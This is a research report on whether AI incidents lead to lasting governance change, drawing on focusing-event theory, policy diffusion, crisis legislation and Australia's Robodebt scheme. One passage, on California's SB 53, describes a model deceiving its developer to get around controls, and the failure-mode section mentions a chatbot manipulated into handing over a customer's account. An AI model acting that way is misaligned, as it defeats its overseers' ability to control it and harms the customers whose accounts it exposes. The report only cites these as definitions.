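# Do AI failure incidents lead to lasting changes in governance?

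## What an AI incident is, and how events are thought to change policy

An AI incident is an event in which people allege that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a simpler automated decision system, caused harm or nearly caused it, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, or police arresting the wrong man because facial recognition software matched his face to someone else's photograph. Once an incident is in the news, governments often respond with a ministerial statement, agency advice, rewritten purchasing contracts, or a new law. It is harder to tell whether the response still has any effect some years later and whether it deals with what went wrong, partly because few people are still checking by then.

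Political scientists have studied this kind of response since the 1970s, mostly after oil spills, hurricanes, earthquakes and attacks on aircraft. They have proposed explanations for how events reach the political agenda, why interest in them fades and how one government comes to adopt another's rules. Their work also gives reasons to doubt that laws passed after a disaster are passed because of it.

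### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI incidents, which its editors build mostly from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated".

"Alleged" means that the database includes documented claims without a finding on whether they are true. "Near harm" is a chain of events that could easily have hurt someone without intervention from outside the system. An incident in which a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power is near harm, but one in which the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not, because the safeguard worked. An AI system is "implicated" if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it.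 The system need not be the main cause, and its developer need not have broken the law.

The loosest term is "AI system". Atherton and McGregor include the rules, databases, human operators and office routines around a model as well as the model itself. Some well-known cases count only under this broad definition, since they involve simple automation and no machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote). Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, "wasn't an artificial intelligence system", according to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it into fortnights, which a spreadsheet can do. The scheme is still an AI incident in the broad sense, because an automatic calculation replaced a judgement about whether a particular person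 owed money.

Legal definitions tend to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, also covers one kind of event in which nobody is hurt. In such an event, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that gets around its controls without injuring anyone may therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU.

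Harm also differs from the failure mode, which is the specific way a system or its use goes wrong. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, failure and security. A fraudster who uses a deepfake generator that works as its makers intended is misusing it. A legal drafting tool that invents a precedent has failed. A support chatbot that a stranger manipulates into handing over a customer's account has a security weakness. All three can cost somebody money, but a rule against one would do little to prevent the other two.

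### From event to policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how governments choose what to work on. He used it for a crisis, a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) call that definition imprecise in *During Disaster* and prefer the one that their co-author Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy, published in 1997.

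Birkland's definition has five parts. The event is sudden, like an explosion rather than a slow leak. It is relatively rare, so people do not see it as an ordinary accident. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", which gives an identifiable group a reason to organise. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have little time to deal with it quietly.

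Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The definition is also narrower than newspaper usage suggests. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 pandemic did not meet it, despite the pandemic's enormous effect on news coverage and on the US Congress, because experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one area. Among AI incidents, a fatal crash fits the definition well, but a faulty benefits system that harms people through letters sent over several years fits it badly. If such a case ever has a sudden event, it is more likely to be a court ruling or a press investigation than the harm itself.

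What an event can do depends on what else is going on. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, sets out Kingdon's account, in which three largely independent streams run through government:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to regard as theirs to solve. Statistics and feedback on existing programmes feed it, and so do focusing events.
- The policy stream holds proposals. Analysts, academics and campaigners develop them, often for years, and the ones that survive tend to be technically workable.
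- The politics stream holds elections, lobbying, changes of personnel and the public mood.

A policy window is a short period when officials recognise a problem, a solution is ready, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who bring these three streams together policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, lobbyists, or researchers unknown to the public.

A solution generally has to exist before the event, because attention usually moves on before anyone can design one. In a standard example recounted by DeLeo and colleagues, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. This is a problem for new technologies. If an AI system fails in a way that nobody has drafted a rule for, the most readily available proposal may be one written for a different kind of failure.

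An event does not open a policy window by itself. Signé reports Birkland's finding that an event's effect varies with the policy field, depending on whether the public already cares, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Signé also describes a model by Nicole Herweg and co-authors that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the "agenda window", a problem is paired with a proposal. In the later "decision window", vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal becomes policy. Many issues get through the first window but not the second. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings in the United States, which rise to the top of the agenda but do not often lead to policy change, in part because rival camps fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

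According to a summary of Kingdon on the Commons Library website, a policy window can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves, there is no single agreed alternative, or people have the impression that somebody has fixed the problem. A prompt statement or a voluntary code may be enough to create that impression, which would make a binding response less likely.

### Why attention fades

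Anthony Downs, an American economist, gave the classic account of fading public interest in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, which described an "issue-attention cycle". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists its five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, the problem exists but the public has not noticed it. In the second, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", people find out about it and believe that government can fix it. In the third, they realise what significant progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, newer issues have displaced the problem, but it still gets somewhat more attention than it did before its discovery.

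Downs drew the cycle from observation and did not measure it. Peters and Hogwood also noted that he did not make clear whether people realise the costs before or after government acts. The order matters a great deal because if legislators act during the enthusiasm, they create programmes and agencies that remain after the mood changes. If they wait until the costs are plain, they may not create any.

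To test the idea, Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, counting each time the government created, replaced or abolished a body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two thirds of the changes in environmental organisation, for instance, came in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. In the five areas where the records allowed a before-and-after comparison, activity fell after the peak decade but still averaged 66 percent higher than before it. The evidence is indirect, since a government can rearrange its agencies without changing what they do, and for two of the five areas the "before" period covers only 1933 to 1939. Still, it suggests that a decline in public interest is separate from a decline in government activity. Public interest may now decline faster than it did in 1972. Signé cites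 research finding that social media speeds up attention cycles and shortens attention spans.

### How a rule spreads

A government may also adopt a rule because another government already has, which political scientists call policy diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence that the rules spread in four ways.

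- Learning: a city restricts smoking in restaurants after seeing similar rules survive elsewhere in its state.
- Competition: a state trims its welfare benefits for fear of attracting claimants from less generous neighbours.
- Imitation: a small city copies the nearest bigger one because it wants people to see it in the same light.
- Coercion: US states raised their drinking ages because they stood to lose federal highway money.

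Learning and imitation are easy to confuse because both produce similar policy texts. Shipan and Volden distinguish them by whether the follower pays attention to the action or to the actor. Someone who avoids a hot stove after seeing another person burn a hand on it has learned from the action. A child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating the actor without thinking about the consequences.

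The routes also differ in timing. The effect of imitation was strong at first and then faded, while learning and competition worked over longer periods. Learning is likely slower because it can take months or years to find out whether a policy works. When a dozen legislatures pass near-identical laws within a few months of a scandal, they can hardly have learned much about the first law's effects. Coercion can also stop a rule from spreading, as when a state forbids its cities to go further than state law, a tactic the tobacco industry promoted.

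Shipan and Volden acknowledge that real cases seldom fit just one mechanism. A neighbouring city's ban on smoking in restaurants, for instance, offers a lesson, changes the competition for diners and sets an example all at once. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, go further and describe the four as a widely accepted but "patchy set of mechanisms".

### Laws, guidance and procurement clauses

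Official responses to an incident differ in how much they can require and how long they are likely to last. Three kinds are common. A law binds everyone it covers. Guidance is official advice that is not enforceable in court on its own. A procurement clause is a term in a government purchasing contract that binds the supplier.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | How fast | Whom it binds | How it ends |
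|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator using powers that a legislature gave it | Usually months to years, though a regulator with existing powers can move faster | Everyone within its scope | Repeal, amendment, an expiry date or a court ruling |
| Guidance | Almost any public body | Days to months | Nobody directly | The issuing body withdraws or replaces it, usually without a vote |
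| Procurement clause | The government body that buys, or the office that sets its contract terms | Weeks to months, starting with new contracts | The supplier that signs | The buyer leaves it out of later contracts; signed contracts keep it until they expire or the parties amend them |

Sidhu and colleagues describe laws that require companies to report incidents by a deadline. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Guidance can recommend the same deadlines, but companies can miss them without breaking the law. A government contract can impose them, but only on companies that want the government's business.

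The table simplifies in places. Guidance can gain legal force indirectly if a court treats it as a measure of reasonable care or a contract requires the supplier to follow it. Some instruments fall between the rows. For example, a US president can direct federal agencies by executive order, which takes effect quickly and needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. The administration that took office in January 2025 revoked Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) recounts. A law is harder to undo, but it may still go unenforced.

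### Lasting change and the case record

In this report, a lasting change is a binding rule that is still in force, and still being enforced, at least two years after the incident. Guidance does not qualify, and neither does a statute that no authority has ever used. The two-year threshold is a convention, but it is long enough for the first wave of attention to have passed. No response to an incident in 2025 or 2026 can meet it by December 2026. For those incidents, we can say only whether a binding rule exists and whether anyone has begun to apply it.

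Five facts make one incident comparable with another, and together they form its case record:

1. The time from the incident to the first official response, of whatever kind.
2. The time to the first binding rule, if there is one.
3. What is in force in December 2026.
4. Evidence of enforcement, such as a fine, a recall, a prosecution or a court order.
5. Whether the rule addresses the cause.

The third fact is the current state of the rules, which matters because first versions often do not survive. Peters and Hogwood distinguish maintenance, in which the original body continues, from termination, in which it disappears, and succession, in which something new takes over the same problem. A rule replaced by a stricter one has not failed in the way that a repealed rule has, but someone who searched only for the original text would miss the difference.

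The fifth fact takes the most judgement, because one must form a view of the failure mode and then compare it with what the rule obliges people to do. Knowing that a law passed is not enough to establish it. DeLeo and colleagues warn that legislation after an event is no evidence that policymakers learned anything, since many such laws do little more than put extra money into existing programmes.

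### Did the incident cause the rule?

A reactive rule is one that a government adopts in response to an incident. Atherton and McGregor define an "incident response" in two ways, as an action that someone takes "because of" an incident and as an action "after" it. Dates can establish that a government adopted a rule after an incident. Establishing that it did so because of the incident is harder, since that requires an idea of what would have happened without the incident.

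Writing on AI policy often skips that step. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) states that high-profile incidents "have driven policy shifts" and cites the opposition to a British visa algorithm, a law on AI in video job interviews and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. The claim may well be right about the visa algorithm, where people objected to a particular system, but the paper names no incident for either law. Three checks help to sort such cases.

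One question is whether a draft of the policy existed before the incident. If it did, the incident cannot be the source of the idea, though it may explain why the policy passed when it did. An earlier draft does not make the incident irrelevant, because under Kingdon's account we should expect the solution to exist before the policy window opens. The incident's likely influence depends on how far the draft had already progressed. If a bill had been stuck for years and passed within months of a disaster, as with the *Exxon Valdez*, the disaster is probably why it passed, whereas a bill already moving through committee with votes to spare might have passed anyway.

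Another check is whether officials cited the event in the text of the rule, in debate or in the announcement. If a bill's sponsors never mentioned the incident, it is hard to argue that it influenced them. A mention is less conclusive, because the sponsors may have wanted the policy all along and cited the incident only because it was useful. Birkland (2018) observes that an event gives advocates of a policy rhetoric that makes their arguments more effective.

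The remaining check is whether places without such an event also acted. If ten states adopt a rule and only one had the incident, the cause may be broader, such as a fall in the price of a technology or a shift in public opinion. Because cities with similar politics and economies may adopt similar rules without influencing one another, Shipan and Volden had to control for those conditions before they could call anything diffusion. The comparison is rarely clear-cut for AI incidents, because news crosses borders within hours, and a state with no incident of its own may be reacting to its neighbour's or copying its neighbour's law. The order of adoption helps, because a place that acted before the incident cannot have been reacting to it.

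Rules can also arrive in a cluster for reasons unrelated to any harm. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which barred new local smoking rules but left localities three months to pass their own first. Localities adopted 89 smoking rules in those three months, compared with 16 in all the years before.

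## Evidence on how often events change policy

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a standard example because a law followed it. Researchers have less reason to write about disasters that led to no change, so a collection of famous cases tends to overstate how often events change policy. A fairer estimate must include events and places regardless of what happened afterwards. Two large studies do this, one on natural hazards around the world and one on mass shootings in the United States.

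### Natural hazards in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested the "disaster-reform hypothesis", the idea that severe or repeated disasters push governments to adopt better policies. They used countries' grades of their own progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan for reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2005. In two-year cycles, participating countries graded themselves on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

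Researchers calculated how far the average grade rose or fell in each of 85 countries between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared that change with the number of hazard events in the country in 2007–2011, and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses from those events. They divided each hazard figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that shocks one country may be routine in another.

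The study found no general association between disasters and progress. Most countries (63 of the 85) reported progress, but those that had just been through an unusually bad few years did not progress more than the rest. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and the result held after controlling for national income, starting grades and type of hazard. Chile and Japan, for example, both suffered economic losses several times their 30-year averages. Chile's grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase of any country, but Japan's did not change, despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

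The study's test rests on only 85 changes in grade, although it drew on 10,976 events. Those events go back to 1970, and most serve only to establish what was normal for each country. The threshold was also low, since an event counted if it caused ten deaths, affected 100 people, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international aid. Few such events would be focusing events in Birkland's sense, and averaging over several years makes the effects of those that were harder to detect. The study is therefore better evidence about whether frequent or costly disasters lead to reform than about whether a single shocking one does.

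The grades could miss real changes too. Officials graded their own governments, and nobody outside verified the grades. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that countries had little reason to inflate their grades, since no money depended on them. But careless grading would also make a real effect harder to detect. The grades leave out regional measures such as the Indian Ocean tsunami warning system, which followed the 2004 tsunami. They also cover only disaster policy, so Japan's unchanged grade does not reflect changes in its energy policy. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Nohrstedt points out that Japan changed that policy after the Fukushima nuclear accident to depend less on nuclear power.

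### Bills and laws after mass shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) measured this more directly in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*. They collected all 20,409 firearm bills introduced in the 50 US state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They also listed mass shootings, defined as incidents in which someone killed at least four people with a gun, excluding gang violence, other crime and most killings within families. They compared legislation before and after a shooting in states that had one and states that did not. Because the timing of a mass shooting is close to random, this comparison gives better evidence of causation than most studies of focusing events.

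A mass shooting in a US state increased the number of firearm bills there by about 15 percent in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13 percent of US gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. News coverage may explain some of the difference, since an extra hour of gun-related stories on the evening news was associated with a 13 percent increase in bills.

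Across all states, the number of gun laws enacted rose by 9 percent after a shooting, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Luca and colleagues found a clear pattern only when they separated states by the party controlling the legislature and laws by whether they loosened or tightened gun restrictions. The number of laws loosening restrictions roughly doubled in states with Republican-controlled legislatures. That number did not change significantly where Democrats were in control, and the study found no significant overall effect on laws tightening restrictions.

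A single legislator can introduce a bill, often with little effort and no expectation that it will pass, but a law needs a majority and usually a governor's signature. The number of bills is therefore a reasonable measure of attention to an issue but a poor guide to what a legislature will do about it. In the terms of Herweg's model, a shooting reliably opens the agenda window, and the party in power largely determines what gets through the decision window. That party may also see the event as support for policies it already wanted. Florida, for instance, allowed teachers to carry guns in schools after the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland.

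The finding about whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions is less secure than the one about bills. Two people classified each law from a summary, but they agreed only about half the time, and the analysis used just 37 percent of the laws. Shootings with ten or more deaths seemed to produce more laws that tightened restrictions under both parties, but that result is based on only 11 cases. The design also cannot detect responses that occur in every state at once, so it may understate the effect of the most notorious shootings.

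### Three nuclear accidents

Neither study explains why similar events lead to reform in one place and not another. Three nuclear power plant accidents offer some clues, and they often come up in the debate over whether an AI "warning shot" would lead to international agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, already existed when all three happened.

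In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission prompted the US regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants. Other countries studied the accident and changed some of their practices, but they signed no treaty. The harm stayed inside the United States, which could correct the failings with its own rules.

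The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The IAEA made that speed possible because it had staff who could draft a treaty and technical experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Plant operators also had a model for their new World Association of Nuclear Operators, an American institute founded in 1979.

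The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan. A prepared institution was therefore not enough by itself to produce binding rules. In 1986, Chernobyl had directly harmed other countries and exposed a gap in international law, since no state had a duty to warn its neighbours. By 2011 that duty existed, and the worst contamination on land was in Japan. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and the Soviet government's new policy of openness probably helped in 1986 as well. The two conventions cover what governments do after an accident, and did not correct the reactor design or operating practices that caused the Chernobyl explosion.

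### Are laws passed in a crisis badly made?

Even when an event does lead to a law, haste may make it a poor one. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued this about US financial regulation and calls the pattern an "iron law". *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out Romano's four claims:

1. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened.
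2. It therefore adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly.
3. The laws will have flaws in any case, because financial markets change unpredictably.
4. The flaws are hard to remove, because the US system makes any law difficult to revise or repeal.

Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of corporate accounting scandals. The Act required companies to have independent audit committees. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano reviewed four studies of such committees and reported that none had found a connection to company performance. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Romano proposes that crisis laws should expire after five or six years unless renewed, with a panel of independent experts reviewing them first.

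Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the first claim on 25 important banking statutes from 1927 to 2010. She counted a statute as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a financial crisis or within two years of its end, and ten of the 25 qualified. These crisis periods made up only a quarter of the years, so the statutes passed at a higher rate during them, but most passed at other times. The crisis-driven statutes were more complex and had more regulatory content. That does not make them worse, and Romano accepts that a complex banking system may need complex rules.

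Critics dispute both the claim about timing and the claim that proposals are "ready-made". *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) uses citations to measure the importance of laws and finds that the crisis pattern fits securities laws well but banking laws much less. Romano objects that the paper's method of selecting laws is unsuitable for testing the theory. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) follows seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections and a bank merger also set off legislation. The advocates behind these laws rarely got their original proposals through without substantial changes. If that is typical, an old proposal can still change to fit the new problem on its way through Congress.

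John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, raises a more basic objection in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that the financial industry normally defeats investors because they are numerous, scattered and badly organised, and that politicians rarely take on the work of organising them except in a crisis. Waiting for a calmer time would then mean no reform at all, which he thinks is worse than a flawed law that Congress can later correct.

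### Do they last?

Coffee worries that the correction goes too far. In Coffee's "regulatory sine curve", regulation rises steeply after a crisis, then declines as the public loses interest while the industry stays engaged. Agencies write the detailed rules half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually legislators cut back the law itself. Downs had described how public attention fades, and Coffee adds an explanation of who gains from it.

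The main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the global financial crisis. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, reports that regulators had drafted elaborate limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Congress had also raised the size threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that the original threshold was probably too low, so not every cut was a favor to lobbyists. He also acknowledges that Sarbanes-Oxley led to an audit requirement that cost small companies too much, and that regulators and Congress soon relaxed it. This counts against Romano's fourth claim, since the flaw was not especially hard to remove.

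Reforms do not always follow this curve. Coffee notes that the US securities laws and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929, survived almost untouched for about half a century. He suggests that they lasted longer because the public had a clearer idea of who was to blame and the laws targeted those people. In Europe, reform after 2008 came more slowly, but as of 2018 there had been no comparable retreat. Coffee tentatively suggests that this is because no single party or election can reverse policy across the European Union.

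Romano also argues that rules survive because companies stop fighting them once they have paid to comply. Large companies may prefer to keep the rules, because the cost discourages smaller rivals. Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, said in a 2015 interview that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

Romano emphasises how hard laws are to change, while Coffee emphasises how easily they erode. Both can be right, because a law may lose its effect while its text stays the same. Congress did not repeal the central parts of Glass-Steagall until 1999, but the Federal Reserve had been loosening its restrictions since the 1980s. Checking only whether the Act was still in force would have missed more than a decade of decline.

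### What drew attention to AI in Washington

The theories above assume that officials notice the harm. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) tested whether they did in the early years of US AI policy. Schiff analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as central to its AI strategy, most of them from the executive branch. Schiff labelled each paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. The study's definition of a focusing event was looser than Birkland's and included technical advances, moves by rival countries and AI victories in games, as well as scandals, disasters and protests.

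Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 mentioned at least one event of another kind. These other kinds made up nearly 96 percent of all the events mentioned. The documents hardly mention wrongful arrests, biased hiring software or self-driving car crashes, although the press had covered all three by 2020. Fifty-seven of the documents discussed ethics in some form, but mostly without referring to anything that had gone wrong. Schiff was the only person who labelled the paragraphs, and he notes that incidents may have influenced legislators or public opinion without appearing in agency reports.

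*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compares 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. A statistical model estimated whether more attention from one group in a given week went with more from another. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of week-to-week variation), members of Congress tweeted about AI 22 percent more than usual. In a second model, which allowed all three groups to influence one another with a delay, public attention also led congressional attention.

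The link held for AI in general and for its economic promise, but not for its ethical risks. Yet ethics grew from almost none of the AI discussion in Congress to about half over the three years, probably because of something other than public tweeting. The lack of a link for ethics is weak evidence, because members of Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject. People who use #AI are also not typical of the public, and Schiff warns that outside events could have influenced several groups at once. Like a bill proposed after a shooting, a tweet shows that a politician has noticed an issue but doesn't show that a law will follow.

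Both studies end before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Governments responded with new AI safety institutes, changes to the draft EU AI Act and an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which produced only a non-binding declaration. In Schiff's terms, the release was a technical advance rather than a scandal, so the response fits the earlier pattern in which new capabilities drew more official attention than harm did. Schiff studied mostly reports, strategies and requests for information, which show what was on policy agendas. By 2026, Sidhu and colleagues could compare incident-reporting laws.

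## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Chaney is an independent member of parliament who wants binding rules for such systems. Over roughly the same years, the Dutch tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often because of small gaps in their paperwork. In both countries, people complained for years before the government admitted the policy was wrong.

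### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records often show only what an employer paid over a year. The welfare agency had long compared the two and treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before claiming a debt.

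A 2015 budget measure changed this, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years and expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. To save that much, it had to take its own staff out of most cases. A computer system now found the mismatch and prompted the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the annual figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then treated any benefit above what the averaged income allowed as an overpayment and could add a 10 percent penalty.

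Suppose someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefit with no earnings. The annual total of A$19,500 (13 × A$1,500) averages out at A$750 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person truthfully reported no income while on benefit but now seems to have hidden A$750 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the agency would claim back A$300 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,900, plus a A$390 penalty, even though the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates earnings in the working half of the year, but the person claimed no benefit then, so the errors do not cancel out.

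The method gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage all year. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to give the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings. The method works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

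The software also had bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Without any bugs, it would still have produced the same A$3,900 debt.

Recipients then had to prove the calculation wrong, in some cases with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to fall back on averaging in most cases.

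### From complaints to a Royal Commission

The government had legal warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet claimed that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

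The online system opened fully in September 2016 and attracted heavy criticism within months. The Senate held an inquiry in 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report. According to a chronology by BTW Media, the Ombudsman recommended clearer letters, staff training and help for vulnerable people. The agency made such changes but kept averaging income. Officials had withheld documents from the Ombudsman, including advice that raised doubts about the scheme's legal basis, according to InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*.

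Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, where some members rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Those decisions applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish them. The agency could therefore lose a case, cancel that one debt and keep using averaging, while other recipients and their lawyers had no way to find out about the decision.

A court case ended this. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged a debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged tax data alone could not establish it. Because of this concession, no judge ruled on the whole scheme. But that same month the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts, and in 2020 it began to cancel debts and refund payments. The court approved a class action settlement in 2021 that added A$112 million, including legal costs, and another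 in June 2026 with A$475 million in further compensation.

A royal commission is a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. The Labor Party promised one on Robodebt while in opposition and set it up in August 2022, after winning the May election. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The government accepted 56 of them, some only "in principle". It did not accept the last, on the secrecy of Cabinet documents, which it regards as a closing observation rather than a recommendation.

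### What Australia has enacted

Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 dealt most directly with automation. The first proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. The second proposed a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. The government had only to "consider" these steps, so it could accept both recommendations without committing itself to a law.

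Neither the framework nor the body exists as of December 2026. The government ran a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports, and in September a spokesperson said that consultations were continuing. That month Chaney introduced a private member's bill that would require risk assessments, notice to the people affected and that humans be able to override high-risk systems. The Ombudsman would audit the systems and oversee a public register. The government is unlikely to support the bill, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, lists no progress after the day the bill was introduced.

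An Australian law of February 2025 requires agency heads and public servants to assist the Ombudsman, gives the Ombudsman fuller access to records, and makes it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the law, the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025), as in force. Its link to the incident is unusually clear, since Robodebt is in the title and the inquiry had recommended both the duty to assist and the access to records.

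The link is weaker for the new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024. The Royal Commission's recommendations refer to the old tribunal as "soon to be replaced", so the plan existed before the report. However, the new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, as the Commission proposed.

Other changes are internal rules. According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), a proposal to Cabinet must now indicate whether it needs new legislation and whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agreed with any legal advice on that point. The Commission wanted ministers to receive the advice itself, but the government preferred summaries. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, also has guidance for officials who commission new bills. Its *Instructor Guidance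 Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises that a computer needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision under it.

From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy law will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this covers ordinary software as well as AI, so a calculation as simple as Robodebt's could fall within it. The requirement gives nobody a new right to have a decision changed. In January 2026, the information commissioner's office published a check of the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so.

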